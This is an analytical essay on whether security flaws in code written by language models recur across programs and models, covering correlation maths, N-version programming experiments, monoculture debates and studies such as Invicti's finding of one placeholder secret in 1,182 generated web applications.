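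The models mostly succeeded on the same flaws. Nearly all of them correctly explained three of the vulnerabilities, but there were at least three others that none explained correctly. GPT-4 succeeded on the widest range of flaws, and the smaller open models did well mainly on a subset of the same ones. The researchers attribute the overlap to a lack of diversity in the training data.

The flaws that no model found are weaker evidence of overlap between the models than they seem. If each model independently missed half of the 15 flaws, all five would miss a given flaw only 3% of the time, and chance alone would leave fewer than one flaw unfound on average. If each missed 70%, chance would leave two or three. The models were poor detectors, and even with similar examples in the prompt, the best gave a correct verdict with a correct explanation only 33% of the time. The pattern among the flaws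 the models found is stronger evidence, but *QuiLL* shows it only as a heatmap and does not calculate the overlap.

Some flaws may be easier to find than others, in which case even models with very different training would find the same ones. The reason for the overlap matters little to a developer choosing a second reviewer. In the earlier example, a reviewing model with 60% recall would have found 24 of the original 40 flaws. If those 24 were spread evenly, it would find six of the ten hidden flaws. If the analyser could also detect 22 of them, the model would find only two of the ten and miss eight.

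The models' results did not fully overlap. Nearly all the models could explain a vulnerability in GPAC, a multimedia program that used numbers from a video file as array positions without checking them. In one run, however, Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder identified the missing check, Llama 3 called the code vulnerable for the wrong reasons, and GPT-4 called it secure. A second model, or even a second attempt, can therefore catch a flaw that the first missed by chance, but it helps much less with flaws that neither model recognises.

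*QuiLL* used flaws written by people, so it does not show whether models are worse at finding flaws in their own code. When reviewing code, models often recognise a defence that they failed to write. In Kabanov's study, a separate security review raised the share of answers that both worked and were secure. Lunghi and colleagues also had models criticise and revise their own programs without an analyser. On RiskyPy, this raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 63.5%, almost as much as Steering did, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 35% to 26%. On SecEvalPlus, it made almost no difference to any of the three models.

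A direct test would have several models write programs, run attacks on them to find the insecure ones, and then ask each model to review its own code and the others'. If models from other companies caught clearly more of the flaws that the original model missed in its own review, paying for a second model would be worthwhile.

Reviewers also compete with attackers, who may have more time. Livshits argues that code that withstands this year's models may not withstand next year's, and that an attacker may have a private model stronger than any the defender can use. A review done when code is written therefore loses value as models improve, which is a good reason to rescan whole repositories when a better detector becomes available.

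## The difference between a lower flaw rate and a lower shared risk

A flaw rate is an average, so it cannot show whether an attacker could use one discovery against many systems. That risk depends on how strongly flaws in different programs are correlated and whether the same attack works on them.

### Flaw rate, correlation and shared risk

The flaw rate p is the probability that a program contains a flaw. For simplicity, assume that p is the same for every program. The pairwise correlation ρ compares how often two programs are both flawed with how often that would happen by chance:

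```
ρ  =  [ P(both flawed) − p² ] / [ p(1 − p) ]
```

If flaws occur independently, two programs are both flawed with probability p², and ρ is 0. If the programs are always both flawed or both sound, ρ is 1. Rearranging the formula gives p + ρ(1 − p) as the probability that one program is flawed given that the other is. With a flaw rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, that probability is 55%.

Among N programs, the expected number of flawed ones is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from Np, does depend on the correlation. Each program contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p):

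```
variance  =  Np(1 − p)  +  N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p)
          =  Np(1 − p) [ 1 + (N − 1)ρ ]
```

For 1,000 programs with a flaw rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the number of flawed programs is about 9 if ρ is 0, 68 if ρ is 0.05 and 300 if ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in a small sample, but across 1,000 programs it makes the standard deviation seven times as large.

Shared risk is the risk that one flaw, or one discovery by an attacker, affects many systems at once. More precisely, it is the probability that a single attack works on at least m of N systems. Neither p nor ρ gives this probability directly, because they describe flaws, not attacks. But an attack can work on all N systems only if all N are flawed, so the probability that all are flawed is an upper limit on the probability that one attack works on all of them.

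### Two causes, two repairs

Suppose programs can be flawed for two reasons. Each program has a flaw of its own with probability 0.3, independently of the others, for instance because of an unlucky choice of token. In addition, a common cause, such as an outdated tutorial that appears many times in the training data, puts a second flaw into every program with probability 0.1. Then:

```
p                  =  1 − 0.7 × 0.9                        =  0.37
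P(both flawed)     =  0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3²                     =  0.181
ρ                  =  (0.181 − 0.37²) / (0.37 × 0.63)      ≈  0.19
P(all N flawed)    =  0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ᴺ                     ≈  0.1 for large N
```

A developer of the model could remove either cause:

| | Both causes | Independent flaw removed | Common flaw removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate p | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
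| Expected number flawed, of 1,000 | 370 | 100 | 300 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 210 | 300 | 14 |
| Chance that all of ten programs are flawed | 10% | 10% | 0.0006% |
| Chance that at least one of ten is flawed | 97% | 10% | 97% |

Removing the independent flaw cuts the flaw rate by almost three-quarters, which would look like a large improvement on any benchmark, but the chance that every program is flawed stays at about 10%. Removing the common flaw lowers the rate by only seven percentage points but almost eliminates that chance. Experiments are needed to find out whether real hardening methods act more like the first repair or the second.

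The correlation ρ can also mislead. It rises from 0.19 to 1 when the independent flaw disappears, because only the common cause remains. Nobody is worse off, so a higher ρ after hardening is not evidence of harm, and researchers should report the chance of joint flaws alongside it.

The better repair depends on the kind of damage one fears. If a company runs ten of these programs on one network, and a break-in through any of them exposes everything, the last row of the table matters most. Removing the independent flaw then greatly reduces the risk, while removing the common one barely changes it. A government worried about losing every hospital's systems on the same day would remove the common flaw instead.

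### When one attack works on many systems

Two programs can have the same type of flaw, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), but require different attacks. An attacker who knows that a model is prone to this flaw therefore knows only what to look for, and may not be able to reuse the same attack.

The flaw may also be in the same feature. Suppose a model tends to write password-reset pages that allow unlimited guesses at a short numerical code. After breaking into one system this way, an attacker can go straight to the reset page of the next. The attacker will probably need to adjust the attack, because the web address, form field names or code length may differ.

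Programs can even share the identical exploitable detail, as in this invented example:

```python
SIGNING_KEY = "my-secret-key"

def login_token(user):
    return sign({"user": user}, SIGNING_KEY)
```

The server signs each login token with a key so that it can later recognise the token as its own. If 1,000 programs use the same key and token format, an attacker who learns the key from one of them can forge tokens for users of all the others. An attack works unchanged on many programs only if the detail it exploits is identical in all of them.

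Automation makes it easier to reuse an attack on programs that have a flaw in the same feature but differ in the details. A script that tries common web addresses and field names can attack many different password-reset pages, and a coding agent could adapt the attack to the rest. Sharing only a type of flaw helps an attacker much less, because most of the work of finding the flaw in each program remains.

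An identical detail can create shared risk even when the correlation is zero. Suppose the model writes the key above in 30% of programs, at random. Finding it in one program doesn't change the chance that the next one has it, so ρ is 0, but an attacker who learns the key can still enter about 300 of 1,000 systems. In the example with two causes, removing the common flaw therefore prevents large attacks only if the independent flaws require different attacks. Researchers need to measure both how often flaws occur together and whether the same attack works on them.

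### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers studied shared flaws long before code models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail at the same time, so the majority will almost always be right.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever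 any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

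Some pairs overlapped far more than the total suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed 936 times in a million, so if the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Each program was correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and their failure rates alone would not have shown this overlap.

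Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults and estimated that about half of these involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is true for the angles concerned in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. In security terms, the programs shared a type of weakness, but an input that triggered it in one usually did not affect the others.

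Another shared fault caused failures that overlapped much more. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student handled an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. How often programs with the same mistake fail together depends on the rest of their code, so researchers have to run every program on the same inputs as well as read the code.

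The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. It also measured ordinary failures on random inputs, while an attacker searches for the rare input that causes a failure. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) replicated the experiment with code models and also found that programs failed together more often than they would if they failed independently.

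### Hard inputs as a common cause

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce correlated failures. Let θ(x) be the share of programs that fail on input x, out of all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

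```
P(both fail)  =  average of θ²  =  p² + Var(θ)
```

where p is the average of θ, and Var(θ) is its variance across inputs. Substituting this into the definition of correlation gives

```
ρ  =  Var(θ) / [ p(1 − p) ]
```

Different programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, when one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so other programs are more likely to fail on it too.

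*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates this with five possible inputs. One accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while each of the others causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in this example they do so 0.37% of the time, over 100 times as often. The correlation between their failures is about 0.64, despite the low failure rate.

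The same algebra works for code models if x is a programming task and θ(x) is the share of the model's programs for that task that contain a flaw. The two invented models described earlier each wrote 30 insecure programs out of 100. For one, θ is 0.3 on every task, so the variance of θ and ρ are both 0. For the other, θ is 1 on three tasks and 0 on seven, so the variance is 0.21 and ρ is 1. A benchmark that records results for each task could estimate ρ, although with only a few programs per task, researchers would have to allow for chance differences between tasks.

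Two models can have the same p and ρ but differ in how likely they are to produce many flawed programs for the same task. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, and changing the two-cause example supports their doubt. In the original example, θ is 1 for a tenth of tasks and 0.3 for the rest. If θ is instead 0.58 for half of the tasks and 0.16 for the other half, the flaw rate is still 0.37 and the correlation still 0.19, but the chance that ten programs for the same task are all flawed falls from 10% to 0.2%. The difference comes from the tasks on which the model always fails, so a benchmark meant to measure shared risk should report how many such tasks there are.

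Extra versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But the gain is smaller than it would be if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five.

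Using different methods to write the programs may help more. In Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, each method has its own pattern of difficulty. For two methods A and B, the chance of a joint failure is

```
P(both fail)  =  p_A × p_B  +  Cov(θ_A, θ_B)
```

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose a system has two equally common tasks. Method A produces a flaw in 60% of login pages and no file uploads, while method B does the reverse. Each method has an overall flaw rate of 30%, so if their flaws were independent, both would produce a flawed program for the same task 9% of the time. In this example, that never happens. In theory, then, diverse methods can have a lower joint flaw rate than independent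 ones.

Using different methods lowers the shared risk only if different problems are hard for each method. The programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment came from two universities, which offered some variety, yet all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Similarly, using models from two companies lowers the shared risk only to the extent that the models fail on different tasks, which cannot be determined from their average flaw rates.

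### The monoculture argument

In 2003, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and other security experts argued that software monocultures, in which nearly everyone runs the same product, are dangerous, and that Microsoft was the largest source of them. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, compares the danger to the Irish potato famine, in which one disease destroyed genetically identical crops. In *Monopoly*, Geer blamed both the "identicality and flaw density" of Windows, roughly the sameness of its flaws and their rate.

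Marcus Ranum, another security expert, rejected the argument, which has drawn several other objections. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) points out that much of the argument assumed Microsoft was insecure, and that the company later began to take security seriously. This objection has some merit because identical copies of a program share every flaw. Flaws in the copies have a correlation of 1, so the chance that all copies are flawed equals the flaw rate, and any reduction in the rate reduces the shared risk by the same amount. When a model generates programs separately, the flaw rate can fall while the shared risk stays the same.

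Diversity also has drawbacks. In *CyberInsecurity*, a mailing-list reply to supporters of the argument, Weimer (2003) preferred that companies put enough resources into protecting a uniform environment, since many had done nothing against recent waves of malware. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, adds that diversity lowers the risk of a single catastrophic failure by increasing the number of places where something can go wrong. The two-cause example shows the same trade-off: at least one of ten programs is flawed 10% of the time with only the common flaw, and 97% of the time with only independent flaws. By 2010, Schneier himself thought that making existing infrastructure able to survive attacks was more important than diversity, though he still considered monocultures dangerous.

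A uniform system is also easier to patch. The supplier can write and test one fix for every customer, whereas ten different products may need ten fixes from ten suppliers. This advantage can outweigh the danger of a shared flaw if the supplier learns of the flaw before attackers do and customers install the update quickly. If attackers find it first, they can break into many systems before the fix arrives.

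This advantage mostly disappears when the shared flaw is in generated code. Geer later extended his argument to OpenSSL, an encryption library used in many products, according to a Slashdot post by chicksdaddy, *OpenSSL*. The library's maintainers can fix a flaw in one place, although every product then has to adopt the new version. But when a model has written the same faulty login check into 1,000 separate programs, no supplier maintains them all. Retraining the model changes only the code it writes afterwards.

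The owners of those programs have to find and repair the flaw themselves. A new scanner rule can help them, especially if the faulty code is almost identical everywhere. For example, a hard-coded signing key is easy to search for. But if the code is public, attackers can run the same search.

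## Evidence that flaws recur within and across models

Geer and Schneier worried about identical copies of one product. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) raised a similar worry about code that models write afresh each time. They define generative monoculture as a model's outputs varying less, in some chosen respect, than its human-written training data. For code, one such respect was the choice of algorithm. They measured the overlap between two solutions to the same problem by dividing the number of algorithms the solutions share by the number that appear in either. GPT-4's correct solutions covered a narrower range of algorithms than human ones, and simple changes to the sampling settings or the prompt did not restore the variety.

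Wu and colleagues conjectured that programmers who rely on the same assistants might end up with similar vulnerabilities across several large technology companies, but they measured properties such as correctness, speed and similarity, not security. They also noted that narrow output can be an advantage, since the models favoured correct and efficient solutions. The danger depends on whether the repeated patterns contain flaws. For example, a model that always wrote parameterised queries would produce code with very little variety and no SQL injection.

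### Repeated findings within one model

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked directly for repeated flaws. Six models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Cursor's Composer and xAI's Grok) wrote 1,050 programs in total. Of these, 900 were web applications from WebGenBench, a benchmark that describes websites for a model to build. The descriptions covered five domains, including online shops, social media and internal company tools. Every model received ten descriptions in each domain, five of them in five different wordings each and the other five in a single wording. The remaining 150 programs were smaller applications from a second benchmark.

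CodeQL and Semgrep scanned the code. A labelling program then linked each finding to one of 59 features that a user can see, such as logging in or uploading a file, based on names and web addresses in the surrounding code. The researchers counted pairs of a feature and an analyser rule, for example "login" with "insecure random number", and counted each pair once per program. Three of their four measures use the same formula on different groups of programs:

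```
recurrence  =  pairs found in two or more programs of the group
               ─────────────────────────────────────────────────
               pairs found in at least one program of the group
```

The groups are programs with the same feature, programs for different wordings of the same task, and programs from the same domain. The fourth measure, transfer, is the share of a domain's pairs that also occur in at least one program from another domain.

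| Model | Same feature | Same task, reworded | Same domain | Transfer from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 21.4% | 31.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2% | 25.1% | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 29.8% | 36.1% | 52.8% |
| Composer | 43.9% | 35.5% | 46.4% | 57.3% |
| Grok | 31.4% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| Average | 40.6% | 24.5% | 36.2% | 53.7% |

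Many findings recur. On average, about a quarter of the pairs found across a task's five versions appeared in at least two of them. The rest appeared in only one, so rewording the task, or just making a new attempt, often changed which flaws the program had.

A pair can recur by chance, so these percentages are not correlations. If a model makes a certain mistake in 10% of its programs, independently each time, and the mistake appears in at least one of five programs, there is a 20% chance that it appears in more than one. With 25 programs, the chance is 79%. The measure therefore rises with the size of the group and does not distinguish a frequent flaw from a correlated one. Kordonsky and colleagues do not report the percentages that would be expected if flaws were independent.

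The same problem affects their most striking result, that transfer exceeded recurrence within a domain for all six models, by about 17 percentage points on average. They conclude that many flaws come from the model and not from the particular kind of website. But a pair counts as recurring within a domain only if a second program from that domain has it, while a match in any of the four other domains counts as transfer. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 2% of its programs in every domain, and each domain has 25 programs. The expected recurrence within a domain is then 22%, and the expected transfer is 87%. A gap in this direction is therefore unsurprising. The transfer figures are still informative, since more than half of the pairs found in one kind of website also appeared in another.

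Some of the higher recurrence figures are based on very few findings. Four of the six models had 100% recurrence for the feature "register a new account", but a typical feature was associated with only three different analyser rules, so 100% can mean two or three repeated findings.

The repeated findings also vary in severity. The published list for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a missing request limit for 15 of 22 features. On a login page, this can let an attacker guess passwords without restriction, but it matters much less on a page for browsing products.

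A manual review of a random sample confirmed 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's. Kordonsky and colleagues take this to mean that their measures are conservative, but the measures could equally overstate recurrence, because an analyser's false alarms are not random. If a rule wrongly flags a harmless way of writing a login page, it will do so every time the model writes the page that way, and the false alarm will look like a recurring flaw. The measures also do not test whether an attack would succeed. They show that the same rule often fires on the same feature, which is weaker than showing that two programs share an exploitable detail.

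### How much the models have in common

The same study offers some evidence on whether different models repeat the same flaws. For each model, the researchers compiled a profile of the analyser rules most strongly associated with each feature, then tested it on new applications by the same model. With CodeQL, the profile predicted at least one finding in 69% of the applications, compared with about 10% for a random list of the same length. With Semgrep, the figures were 73% and about 20%. A random list is easy to beat because some rules fire far more often than others, but with the three most common Semgrep rules left out, the profiles still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 18% for random lists.

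Checking applications against a different model's profile lowered coverage (the share of an application's findings that the profile predicted) by an average of 16.4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.36. These figures imply a fall from about 62% to about 46%, so a profile from the wrong model achieved about 74% of the coverage of the right one.

Kordonsky and colleagues emphasise the loss, which shows that each model has its own profile, but the part that remains matters at least as much for shared risk. If it holds more widely, a company that switches models to avoid its competitors' flaws would avoid only some of them. However, the result comes from Semgrep alone, and some of the shared findings may be common in any web application. The study had no human-written websites for comparison, so it cannot distinguish what models share only with each other from what they also share with human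 programmers.

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared models more directly but on a very small scale. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write three Python scripts for office tasks: collecting product prices from a website, sending templated e-mails and sorting new files into folders. Each assistant wrote each script once. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts and merged its findings into 17 classes of flaw. Nine of these classes appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two.

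Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the type of task and not from any particular assistant, but their study design makes this hard to test. Their prompt told Claude Code to list at most five issues per script, and it listed 45 across nine scripts, so every script reached the limit. The counts therefore cannot show whether one assistant's scripts had fewer flaws than another's. The only reviewer was also a language model, and nobody confirmed its findings by hand. If it tends to raise the same five issues for any script that sends e-mail, the overlap is partly a result of that tendency.

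Chance would also produce a large overlap here. The three assistants' scripts contained 13, 14 and 12 of the 17 classes. Three random selections of those sizes would share about 7.6 classes on average (17 × 13/17 × 14/17 × 12/17), not far below the nine observed. This comparison somewhat understates the significance of the overlap, because it leaves out flaws that the assistants could have introduced but didn't. Nine shared classes would be more surprising if drawn from a longer list of possible flaws.

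Some of the shared flaws may also come from the prompt. All three price-collecting scripts could fetch addresses on a company's internal network (server-side request forgery), but the prompt had asked for a script that accepts any address the user supplies. A human programmer given the same prompt might well have written the same thing. Whether such a flaw comes from the model or the prompt matters little to someone defending a network, but it affects the remedy, since switching models would not help if the prompt is the cause.

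### One secret in 1,182 applications

The clearest evidence of an identical detail recurring comes from Invicti, a company that sells security scanners. For its *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher used models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller ones to generate 20,656 web applications. The prompts asked for production-ready code and varied the theme, programming language and framework, but 1,182 of the applications (5.7%) contained the same placeholder secret.

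A web application may use a secret like this to sign login tokens, as in the invented `SIGNING_KEY` example earlier. In one of the generated applications, Invicti used a similarly predictable key to turn an ordinary customer's token into an administrator's. Several models produced the most common secret, and each model also repeated certain secrets of its own across unrelated applications. Default user names and passwords recurred in the same way. Invicti attributes this repetition to examples in the training data, which is plausible for a phrase that people have long used as a placeholder for a real key.

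The secret appeared "somewhere" in each of the 1,182 applications, which could include a sample settings file whose values the owner is supposed to replace. Invicti does not report how many of the applications would sign tokens with it, so the count does not show how many an attacker could break into. Nobody had put these applications into service. Invicti also has a commercial interest in the result, since it has added checks for these secrets to its scanner. However, it has published all the applications, so anyone can repeat the count with a text search.

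The researcher found far fewer cases of SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal than he had expected, especially from the larger models. In one application, the database code used parameterised queries and validated its input carefully, but the application signed its login tokens with the key GPT-5 used most often. A model can thus improve on most benchmarks and still leave many systems vulnerable to anyone who discovers one shared key. This case is only an illustration, because Invicti did not give the same prompts to older models.

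Invicti's results are also a reason to be cautious about recurrence figures based on analysers. The researcher ran several static analysers on the applications and checked a few dozen of the most serious warnings by hand. Only a handful were real, a far smaller share than the 74% and 82% that Kordonsky and colleagues report. The two checks covered different tools and warnings, and the reviewers may have judged them more or less strictly. If Invicti's results are more typical, many of the recurring findings may be false alarms.

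### Wrong answers to the same tests

None of these security studies tests whether programs share flaws more often than they would if the flaws were independent. Two replications of Knight and Leveson's experiment do test this, but only for functional failures, in which a program gives the wrong answer.

Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests. For each remaining pair of programs for a problem, they compared the number of tests that both failed, O, with the number expected if the failures were independent:

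```
E  =  F₁ × F₂ / T
Z  =  (O − E) / (standard deviation of O if failures were independent)
```

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests, out of T, that the first and second programs failed. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, E is 0.9, and Z is 3 if they fail the same three.

The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On the ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if failures were independent. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, especially on edge cases. Programming language had a smaller effect, and prompt style had almost none. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average Z of 0.80, while one pair of weaker models had 2.40.

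Part of this overlap comes from the tests. The calculation of E assumes that all tests are equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty alone makes failures coincide. But uneven difficulty cannot easily explain why failures overlap more for two programs from the same model than for two from different models, which suggests that each model also has its own recurring mistakes.

To see what the overlap costs, the researchers simulated majority voting among three or five programs. They define reliability as the share of cases in which the group passes every test for a problem:

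| | One program | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of the gain expected under independence | – | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The same share, all programs from one model | – | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| The same share, at least two models | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting across five programs raised reliability by three points. If that is 44% of the gain expected from programs that fail independently, independent programs would have reached about 0.95. Using different models recovers more of the possible gain than repeating one model, but still less than half. Voting also cannot make weak programs strong. The best pair of models reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

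The same mistake can make programs fail in different ways, so counting shared failures can miss it. The researchers read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault: they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its cells were arranged. Eleven of the 34 came from one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On another problem, four models produced 209 of 254 programs that were too slow in the same way.

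The experiment probably overstates how often current models fail together on such problems. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest commercial models, and the strongest models they tested had the most distinctive failures. They also removed problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, because those problems are of little use for measuring overlap.

### The mistake that voting could not remove

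Ron and colleagues stayed closer to the 1986 experiment. They gave Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor specification to five coding agents, running 23 models and writing in Pascal, Python or Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. They ran those programs on one million random inputs, as in the original experiment.

Twenty-seven programs, more than half, never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably make programs fail on different inputs, and programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same ones.

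Majority voting still seemed to help a great deal. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The researchers call this strong evidence that the technique is useful in practice.

The number 419 shows what lies behind the improvement. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, and two others shared ten further failures. A group of three then fails on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 groups. On that reading, the averages break down as follows:

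| Average failures per million inputs | Single program | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost every failure that programs did not share, most of which came from one very poor program, but it did little about the shared fault. The 419 failures from that fault affected 18 of 48 single programs (37.5%) and still affected 31% of the groups. Voting reduced average failures by two-thirds but reduced the chance of encountering the shared fault by only a sixth.

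The common fault was apparently a mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs instead computed the circle through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so these programs wrongly classify the points as not fitting. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed, however, so a vote among three of them would have been no more accurate than any one alone.

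All of this comes from one specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The overlap might have been much smaller with a specification that had no such trap, or much larger with one that had several.

### Comparison with human programmers

Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other, so the overlap between models matters most if it is larger than the overlap between humans. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using three short mathematical tasks from an online programming contest, such as deciding whether n! is divisible by m. The human programs were submitted before language models were in common use, so no model could have influenced them. Fourteen models each wrote up to 2,000 programs per task, in four languages and with up to five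 randomness settings.

The researchers pair programs and count a failure only if both members fail on the same test. Their measure R is the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of the pairs. For two programs from the same population, with flaw rate p and the correlation ρ defined earlier, it equals

```
R  =  1 / [ p + ρ(1 − p) ]
```

If single programs fail 1% of the time, R is 100 when failures are independent, about 9 when ρ is 0.1, and 1 when the programs always fail together. Even a modest correlation removes most of the possible benefit.

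Almeida and colleagues find that pairing generated programs can improve reliability, especially when they come from different sources, but the gain depends on the task, the language and the generation settings. In their view, correlated failures remain a problem with language models, but the models make varied programs much easier to produce. They also pair generated programs with human ones to see whether models fail where people do or can make up for people's mistakes. The tasks limit how far the results generalize. None involves security, and all are small, old and public, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

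### From wrong answers to security flaws

Functional failures are only indirect evidence about security flaws, partly because ordinary tests expose functional failures. Developers reject programs that give wrong answers, and models trained on test results learn to avoid writing them, but neither discourages security flaws that pass the tests. Security flaws could therefore be more widely shared among models than wrong answers are.

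There are also reasons to expect less overlap between web applications than between contest programs. A contest problem has one correct answer and a few tempting mistakes, but a model writing a web application can choose the libraries, layout and password storage. Even applications with the same type of flaw may therefore need different attacks. In the experiments on functional failures, an overlap means that the same input made both programs fail, which is close to a single attack working on two systems.

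A direct test would have several models write the same applications many times, then run the same attacks against every version. Researchers could compare how often the same attack succeeded against multiple versions with the rate expected if flaws were independent, both within each model and between models. BaxBench comes close to this design, and its results for each task and attack would be sufficient for a first estimate if they covered enough attempts per model. Repeating the test on the same models after hardening would show whether shared flaws decrease along with the others.

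## Whether hardening leaves the remaining flaws correlated

No published study appears to have measured how strongly security flaws are correlated before and after hardening. The concern that hardening lowers the flaw rate but leaves the shared flaws in place therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Hardening mainly removes the flaws that its training data and checkers cover.
2. Developers of different models use similar data, flaw lists and checkers.
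3. The flaws that remain therefore tend to be the same ones in every model's code.
4. One discovery by an attacker can therefore still affect many systems.

### What hardening removes

In model-editing experiments by Sun and colleagues, DINM removed about a quarter of the insecure programs for the nine CWEs that the training data covered, but only 8% for 17 others.

The co-decoding method CoSec showed the opposite pattern in the same tests, although its small model was trained on the same pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. It removed about 2% of the insecure programs for the covered CWEs and 6% for the others. Sun and colleagues suggest that the small model learns general signs of insecure code instead of specific patterns. Both effects are small, and the tests used only 24 and 29 prompts. Still, they show that the benefit of training can extend beyond the flaws in the data.

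The checker may limit hardening more than the training data does, because training against an analyser leaves the flaws that the analyser cannot detect. Training on exploit tests could remove some of these flaws, but only those that a test can trigger, so the model cannot learn from attacks that nobody thought of.

### How similar the data and checkers are

Published hardening research draws on very few sources. SVEN, SecVecCoder, CoSec and the editing techniques all use the pairs that He and Vechev checked by hand, and SafeCoder adds its own examples to them. The original tests of SVEN and SafeCoder and most of the editing experiments used CodeQL to check security. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), which describes a way to correct a model's internal activations, also used CodeQL.

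Research practice encourages this overlap. Sun and colleagues applied every edit to every model, including edits for mistakes the model did not make. They explain that choosing edits for each model would have made a fair comparison harder. This is a good reason in an experiment, but a company improving one product does not need to treat all models alike.

The best objection is that commercial laboratories may work quite differently from academic researchers. They can pay experts to write private training examples and can run exploit tests on a large scale, but they publish too little for outsiders to judge how much their methods overlap. Training data can also differ when developers follow the same procedure. *ProSec* (2024) generates programming requests that lead a particular model to produce vulnerable code, then uses the same model to generate the repairs. Two developers using it would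 get different examples because their models make different mistakes.

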